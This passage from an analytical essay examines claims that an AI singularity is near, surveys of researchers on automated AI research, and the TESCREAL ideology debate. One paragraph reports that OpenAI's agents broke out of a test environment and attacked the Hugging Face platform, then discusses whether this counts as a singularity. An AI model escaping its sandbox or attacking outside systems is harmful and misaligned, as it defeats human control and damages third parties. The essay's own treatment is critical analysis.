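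The company has to estimate these figures itself, and founders are poor judges of their own caution. OpenAI's founders thought they would be more responsible than Google, and Anthropic's founders thought much the same about themselves compared with OpenAI. If five companies each believe they are the most careful, all five have the same reason to build, even though at least four of them are wrong.

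The history so far also counts against the fourth premise. DeepMind had few serious rivals in 2010. When OpenAI's ChatGPT became a sensation at the end of 2022, Hassabis told Mallaby, "this is war". According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he said in June 2026 that AI is arriving in "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history, and he worried about a race to the bottom. Nobody can know whether some other company would have started the same race a few years later without OpenAI.

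OpenAI tried to limit this danger in its 2018 charter by promising to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first. But OpenAI itself has to decide whether a competitor qualifies, and it is unlikely to say yes because it was founded on the belief that its rivals were less careful.

The first premise, that others will build superintelligence anyway, can also make itself true. If everyone who fears it builds it because they expect others to, they give one another a reason to build it. Altman wrote in 2017 that AI probably could not be stopped, but two years earlier he had thought American companies were so far ahead that a little regulation would not let anyone overtake them.

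The best argument for building AI is that a leading company can study the most advanced systems directly and that its competitors listen when it asks for restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". An outside critic would have had a much harder time getting that response. But if the leading companies can agree to slow down, they have more control over when superintelligence arrives than the first premise suggests.

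### What the executives mean by the word

Musk has used the word "singularity" most freely. In February 2025 he declared that "we are on the event horizon of the singularity", as Klainerman notes. An opinion article in Fair Observer reports that he announced in January 2026 that we had entered it, and he repeated the claim that July. His reason, given in a post that Axios quotes, was that AI was "already superhuman at many things". This is a weak reason, because computers have been superhuman at arithmetic since the 1940s and at chess since the 1990s without any intelligence explosion.

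In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote in June 2025 that humanity was past the event horizon. In *Past the event horizon?*, Kahn (2025) took the event horizon to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Altman's evidence was more modest than that, namely that researchers could use AI to do AI research faster. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" but distinguished it from a system rewriting its own code autonomously. He also described slower loops, in which revenue from AI funds more data centres and robots eventually build more robots.

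Vinge used the black hole to represent the limits of knowledge, while Altman uses it more as an image of a point of no return. A traveller falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special on crossing the horizon, and Altman likewise expects people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes. He also predicts what life past the horizon will include, such as robots that can do tasks in the real world in 2027. Under the strong form of Vinge's claim, such predictions would be impossible.

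Altman's picture is closest to Kurzweil's. He writes that the singularity happens "bit by bit", and that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, although it is one smooth curve. But an exponential looks like that from every point, so this is no more reason to think the takeoff had started by 2025 than by 1975.

Altman's tone has changed a great deal since 2015, when he did not consider a good outcome the default. His 2025 essay still puts solving alignment first, but most of it is about benefits. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi accuses him of trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when, by default, it will not. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) says that many of Altman's statements sound like sales pitches. When he wrote the 2025 essay, his company needed enormous investment, so it is weaker evidence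 of what he believes than his 2015 posts. He may also have become less worried after ten years of working with AI.

In July 2026, soon after OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Altman said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, asked Brian Jackson of the Info-Tech Research Group whether the attack proved Altman right. Jackson thought it did not, because the agents were still pursuing a task people had given them and OpenAI could shut them down. He thought a singularity would require AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself. Good's argument requires less, because his machines could set off an intelligence explosion while doing exactly what people had asked, as long as people kept asking for better machines.

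Hassabis places the singularity in the future. He said in June 2026 that in ten years people would realise they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity". He expects AGI to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster. This claim is about acceleration and does not imply that the future is unknowable.

The companies' research plans are better evidence than these metaphors, because people are paying for them. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would be a large part of the machine that Good described. Axios reports that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of another AI company, joined OpenAI to lead its work on recursive self-improvement, and that a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left to start Discovery Loop, which plans to build an automated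 research system and use it first to improve its own AI designs. That resembles Yudkowsky's seed AI, except that the money and computing power come from Google and venture capitalists. Investors consider the feedback loop worth betting on, but they need not believe in an intelligence explosion, because a loop that only doubled the pace of research could repay them.

### What AI researchers think

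Executives' statements are a poor guide to what researchers believe. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

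Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth for technical reasons, most often limited computing power, so at least 11 both named the risk and expressed such doubts. These views are consistent, because faster AI research would amplify other dangers and leave regulators further behind even if it never became an explosion.

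The interviewers' definition also makes agreement easier. They described an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI, ever faster, so that capabilities grow exponentially. In the growth models, exponential growth is the borderline case, and capability runs away only if growth is faster than that. Someone who accepted the interviewers' definition might still reject Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's forecasts.

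Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles. All the company researchers said they and their colleagues regularly discussed recursive improvement at work. One said leaders raised worries about it themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. Another defended the word "singularity" and called it an event horizon, because he could not see what would happen after someone built a system that quickly improved itself. A doctoral student, by contrast, said academics who raised the subject risked looking like crackpots.

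Each group had an explanation for the other's views. A former company researcher said that people inside the companies had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. Sceptics replied that companies have reasons to exaggerate because they have to impress investors. Several participants pointed out that strong believers tend to leave universities for the companies. If so, part of the difference between the groups existed before anyone saw a company's unpublished results, which makes company researchers' greater confidence weaker evidence that they know something academics do not.

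How Field and colleagues recruited participants probably increased the level of concern they found. They invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed. If everyone who declined was unconcerned, the 20 who named the risk would be 11% of those invited. They found seven participants by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion", and eight through workshops on subjects such as self-improving models. The other ten came through recommendations and professional contacts from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, which also paid for the study. People found in these ways were more likely than a typical AI researcher to have thought about the danger. Field and colleagues did look for critics, and asked participants to recommend people who disagreed with them.

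The interviewers discussed the scenario *AI 2027* and the idea of an intelligence explosion with participants before asking how worried they were, which may also have affected their answers. One author developed the interview categories alone, and Anthropic's Claude sorted the answers for some of the counts. The study is therefore much better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view.

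Respondents were less alarmed in a larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), for which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Grace's team asked some of them about a modern version of Good's argument, in which AI does nearly all research and development and the feedback makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Slightly over half gave the argument about an even chance or better of being broadly correct, but "about even" covered probabilities from 41% to 60%, and more people considered the argument unlikely than likely.

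Only about 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part, similar to the response rate in the interview study. But Grace and colleagues selected researchers based on where they had published, not on existing interest in self-improving AI. The respondents answered in 2023, when AI did almost none of the work at the leading companies, and some may have changed their minds since.

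## Does ideology explain the drive to build superintelligence?

Some founders of AI companies read the same authors as the singularitarians, went to their conferences and took their money. In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres make the much stronger claim that seven overlapping movements with roots in eugenics motivate the pursuit of AGI. Others explain the same pursuit by profit, curiosity or competition. None of these explanations settles whether an intelligence explosion could happen.

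### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and Torres call the seven movements the TESCREAL bundle, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means a community founded by Yudkowsky that studies how to form true beliefs and make good decisions. Effective Altruists try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. Longtermists believe that the effects of our actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

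In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a conversation between Gebru and Torres, Torres says the acronym TESCREAL began as a way to save space, because they kept having to list one person after another's ties to several movements. Bostrom, for example, took part in the Extropian movement, is a close colleague of Goertzel's and helped to found longtermism. His institute at Oxford also shared offices for years with the main Effective Altruist organisation.

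*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises their evidence, which comes from leading figures' writings, journalists' reports on projects and their funding, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They conclude that the movements share ancestors, members, visions of utopia and apocalypse, and rich supporters. They say these supporters, including Musk, Thiel, Tallinn, Altman and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, have together contributed tens of billions of dollars. A total that large presumably includes investments, and someone who buys shares in an AI company may just want a return.

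Some of the people named have accepted the description, at least in part. Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’* reports that Musk called longtermism "a close match for my philosophy". It also quotes Andreessen's Twitter profile, which for a while included the word "TESCREAList", though he may have meant it as a joke.

Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI do not hold these views, but still think the ideologies drive the race to build it. Torres goes further in *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry, writing that the race "emerged to fulfill the cosmic mission of realizing utopia". The dates support only part of this claim. Torres traces the movement to the early 1990s, but Good was writing about an intelligence explosion in 1959, and AI researchers hoped for human-level machines from the start. The movement therefore did not give researchers the goal, though it may have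 helped turn it into a well-funded race.

### The eugenics charge

Eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by influencing who had children. Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. The first began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, whose followers encouraged supposedly superior people to have more children and tried to stop others from having any. The second followed advances in genetic engineering and biotechnology, which might change people within one generation. Torres considers transhumanism part of this history because twentieth-century eugenicists, including Julian Huxley, developed it.

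Transhumanists answer that they want individuals to choose for themselves, whereas the old eugenicists relied on the state. Torres thinks a "liberal eugenics" would also restrict freedom in practice. Employers or insurers might come to expect enhancement, for instance. But this objection applies to altering people, and a company can build a superintelligent machine without altering anyone. Gebru finds a more direct link in Goertzel's wish to create minds that go beyond human ones. The eugenics charge is strongest against the successor view, because some of its defenders rank humans below machines and would accept the loss of humanity.

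Gebru and Torres also argue that the old prejudices survive. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, describes racism, sexism, classism and ableism as widespread in the movement to build AGI. As evidence, they cite offensive statements by leading figures, approving references to Charles Murray, known for his claims about race and IQ, and a general preoccupation with IQ. Torres's series of articles on the subject began with an email that Bostrom wrote as a graduate student in 1996, for which he apologised in 2023. These examples show that some influential people have held such views, but not how common the views are. Measuring that would require surveying the movement and comparing it with similar groups outside it.

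Good's argument does not depend on IQ either, because the growth models built on it require only a measure of how much research a system completes.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) draws on the theorist Sylvia Wynter to argue that the promised utopias claim to liberate all humanity but leave out Black and marginalised people. According to a Social Science Research Council review, the book *Disabling Intelligences* finds eugenic logic in the use of generative AI for writing, because it pushes people towards conformity. This second criticism would apply regardless of who had founded the AI companies.

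### The harms and the proposed remedy

Gebru and Torres object above all to systems without a defined purpose. Engineers who build a program to detect one disease can test it on patients with and without that disease, but nobody can write a complete set of tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. Such systems also use enormous resources, and their developers often cannot document the huge training datasets. Gebru and Torres add that companies avoid responsibility for harm to workers and users by describing software as if it were human, and present themselves as guardians of humanity by talking about existential risk. They recommend "well-defined, well-scoped systems".

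A company that cared only about money could cause all of these harms, so the recommendation may be right even if the thesis about ideology is wrong. But limiting AI to defined tasks would not necessarily prevent an intelligence explosion, because designing a more efficient learning algorithm is itself a defined task, and engineers can test the result. A policy meant to stop machines from improving machines would have to restrict that task specifically.

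The writer Adam Becker, quoted by Religion News Service, thinks that people who predict destruction by superintelligence "serve the same interests" as those who promise salvation. That may be true of a company that warns about its own product while selling it. It is much less plausible for MIRI, because the treaty it wants would stop the leading companies from building their next generation of systems.

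### Brennan's reply

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan accepts that the term “TESCREAL” can help outsiders. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks delay leads to deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future and that minds descended from humanity should spread through space. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant.

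Brennan objects that Torres treats shared assumptions as a single ideology. Americans who share a belief in elections still vote differently, and an Effective Altruist may worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle space. Torres responds to the example of Yudkowsky and Andreessen by saying that the two camps want the same future and disagree mainly about how likely AGI is to kill everyone. This is a fair description of many of them, but it weakens the claim that the ideology drives the race, since the same vision leads some people to build AGI and others to campaign against it.

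*Whose Safety?* argues that fear of an apocalypse makes people more eager to develop AGI first, which could help defend the thesis that ideology explains the drive to build superintelligence. This fits the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, but their reasoning depended on there being rivals, so the explanation combines ideology with competition.

Torres also considers the ideologies dangerous because their followers might sacrifice living people to benefit trillions of future people. Brennan replies that philosophers often discuss repugnant thought experiments without acting on them, and that large Effective Altruist funders support both present and future people. People who worry about AI generally expect it to arrive this century, so their concern does not rest on a one-in-a-billion chance. If Torres thought an AI catastrophe was as likely as they do, concern for living people would be enough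 to make preventing it a priority. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how likely such a catastrophe is.

Brennan's criticism of Torres's alternative is less convincing. Torres has called for slowing or completely halting technological innovation, and Brennan points out how many people depend on new technology to survive. That is a strong objection to halting innovation, but it is irrelevant to why companies build AGI. Brennan also leaves the eugenics charge largely unanswered.

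### The comparison with religion

In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008) compares popular books on AI, mainly those by Moravec and Kurzweil, with early Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. Geraci and Robinson (2019) list four common elements in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*.

| Element | Ancient apocalyptic writings | Moravec and Kurzweil |
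|---|---|---|
| A corrupt world | Evil forces make good people suffer | Bodies make minds slow, forgetful and mortal |
| A coming break | God will soon defeat evil | Evolving technology will soon overcome the limits of the body |
| New bodies | The saved receive glorified, angelic bodies | People upload their minds into machines |
| Paradise | God establishes a purified kingdom | Minds live for ever and fill the universe with thought |

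Moravec and Kurzweil expect the dead to return as detailed simulations. Geraci takes the resemblance to religious belief as a sign that Western religious traditions shaped these hopes, although most of the writers who hold them reject the God of those traditions.

Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, argues that the promises matter "whether or not they are plausible", because they influence public debate and funding. Kurzweil spoke to Congress in support of nanotechnology research, and more than 1,200 people applied for 40 places on the first graduate programme at his Singularity University, which was backed by Google and based on a NASA campus. Geraci found much less influence on engineering. When he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. He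 writes that Western robotics research for the most part does not and cannot depend on them.

The parallel with ancient apocalyptic writing may help explain why the story of the Singularity spread so easily in the United States, where many people already knew a similar one. It is weaker evidence of where the hopes came from, because people fear death with or without the Book of Revelation, and any campaign to cure a disease promises a better future than the present. The resurrection of the dead and the expectation that everything will soon change are more distinctive, and Moravec and Kurzweil share both with the ancient writers.

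Good's argument fits the pattern badly. It does not depend on new bodies or resurrection, and Good thought the outcome might be human extinction. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, applies Geraci's comparison to present-day warnings of AI doom, but those warnings usually involve no forces of evil. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, concludes that the risks of AI arise from indifference rather than malevolence, as with Bostrom's paperclip maker. He also distinguishes "pulp" singularities, which he does not consider scientific hypotheses, from arguments that deserve an answer.

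Kurzweil accepts part of Geraci's comparison with religion, since he calls his work a "spiritual quest" and has written of the need for a new religion. Transhumanist groups generally call themselves philosophical or scientific. Geraci counts them as religious anyway, defining religion as the negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. That definition might be broad enough to include some academic philosophy. Torres has called TESCREALism a new secular religion. Brennan replies that atheists have long looked for meaning in improving this world, and is "all for religion" if that makes a community religious.

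In the same 2019 symposium, Syed Mustafa Ali criticised Geraci for ignoring the history of race and colonialism, an objection close to the one in *Whose Safety?*.

### Profit, curiosity and competition

The simplest rival explanation is money. According to the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes an April 2025 funding round in which OpenAI raised up to $40 billion explicitly to pursue AGI. SoftBank led the round, and the sum was about 20,000 times what Thiel put into DeepMind. Investors can back AGI on this scale without any vision of the cosmos if they believe that a machine able to do most human work would be worth owning.

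Profit is a weaker explanation for how the drive began, since OpenAI started as a non-profit and DeepMind was far from having a product when Peter Thiel invested. The founders may still have hoped to get rich eventually, but there were quicker ways to make money in software.

Scientific curiosity probably played a part too. Legg wrote a thesis on machine intelligence before there was an industry to join, and people wanted to know how thinking works long before computers existed. But curiosity alone would not lead anyone to build the largest system possible, since a researcher can learn a lot about intelligence from animals and small models.

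Competition explains the speed of development. A company that would prefer to wait may hurry if it expects a rival to take its customers or staff, and governments may reason the same way about each other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) examines the view that a state, usually the United States, should race. This view depends partly on the assumptions that AGI would give the winner a decisive strategic advantage and that another country is racing or soon will be. If China were not planning to build AGI quickly, the United States would have no urgent reason to hurry. Competition therefore cannot explain why the first competitor entered the race, unless it wrongly expected others to be racing.

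These motives can also reinforce one another. A believer may found a company, investors expecting a profit may help it grow, and a rival may copy it out of fear. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives write and speak, notes that longtermism can give people reasons both to warn about AGI and to consider it necessary.

### Evidence that could separate the motives

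Public statements are a poor guide to motive, because someone who believes in humanity's cosmic destiny and someone raising money might use similar language. In a 2024 essay, for example, Altman presented AI as the result of thousands of years of progress that led people to discover how to "melt sand" and make chips. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) argues that such accounts make decisions by particular companies and investors look like the natural course of history.

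Private documents are better evidence of motive than public statements, especially if they were written before a company had anything to sell. In a 2015 email to Musk, Altman said he wanted someone other than Google to build AI first, which suggests that fear and rivalry drove him more than a wish for paradise.

Using shared reading and friendships as evidence of ideological influence requires a comparison group. Geraci's survey found that 30% of robotics enthusiasts had read at least one book of the kind he calls Apocalyptic AI. If the same share of AI company founders had read one, that would be no more than expected of people interested in robots. Gebru and Torres would have a much stronger case if founders of AGI companies were far more involved in the movements than founders of companies that make specialised AI.

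DeepSeek, a Chinese company with no ties to the movements, has also made AGI its goal, which suggests that a company can pursue AGI without belonging to the Californian network. But DeepSeek joined a race that others had started, so it may have adopted their goal along with their methods. Geraci argues that Shinto and Buddhist ideas helped people in Japan to welcome robots without expecting an apocalypse, but Japan also differs from the United States in its industry and labour market, which may explain some of the contrast.

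Motives are easiest to distinguish when they would lead to different actions. If specialised products became more profitable than general ones, a company that wanted only money would switch to them, while one that wanted superintelligence would keep spending on it. If every rival verifiably slowed down, a company that had hurried only because of competition would slow down too, but an accelerationist would not. Amodei and Altman have both said that frontier development needs pacing, and their companies' actions when a slowdown becomes expensive will be better evidence of their motives than their essays are.

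### The genetic fallacy

Even if Gebru and Torres were right about every company, it would not follow that the argument for an intelligence explosion is wrong. Accepting or rejecting a claim purely because of where it came from, or why people like it, is the genetic fallacy. Galton developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression partly to study heredity, the subject of his eugenics, and scientists of every political opinion use them today because they work.

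In *Engineering Prophecies* (2018), Geraci came close to the mistake of doubting a forecast because it resembles religious prophecy. He wrote that the connections between robotic and religious prophecies "call into question the likelihood of transcendent machines". He also gave a better reason for doubt, that no apocalyptic prediction has yet come true. This record is evidence against AI forecasts, provided that they belong in the same category as religious prophecies. Geraci himself pointed out an important difference, which is that technical progress can be measured. Past forecasts about computers are therefore a closer comparison, and their record, including Kurzweil's, is mixed.

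Geraci also thought in 2018 that Moravec's vision seemed little closer to reality than it had in the 1980s. In 2026, according to Anthropic, AI was leading part of the company's research. Moravec's books resembled prophecy just as much in 2018 as in 2026, so no one could have used the resemblance to predict that change.

The origin of a belief affects how much weight to give the believer's word. Suppose that when superintelligence is near, an impartial expert has an 80% chance of saying so, and that when it is not, the expert has a 20% chance of saying it is. Hearing the expert say it is near then multiplies the odds that it is by four. An expert who longs for superintelligence might have an 80% chance of saying it is near in both cases, and that statement would be no evidence. This matters for forecasts that rest on personal judgement, like many of those that followed METR's report, but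 much less for an equation or a published measurement that a hostile reader can check.

When people strongly want a conclusion to be true, that is also a good reason to look harder at the steps that depend on judgement, such as Kurzweil's choice of milestones, a forecaster's scale for measuring intelligence, or the assumption that no bottleneck will slow research. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asks whether the Singularity lies on the path of actual AI research or is only a narrative about fictional machines, and answering that requires examining the research.

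Critics can have motives too. Gebru says that the people funding AGI are in effect preventing her from doing her job, so she has a reason to want them to be wrong. But that doesn't weaken her objection that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything.
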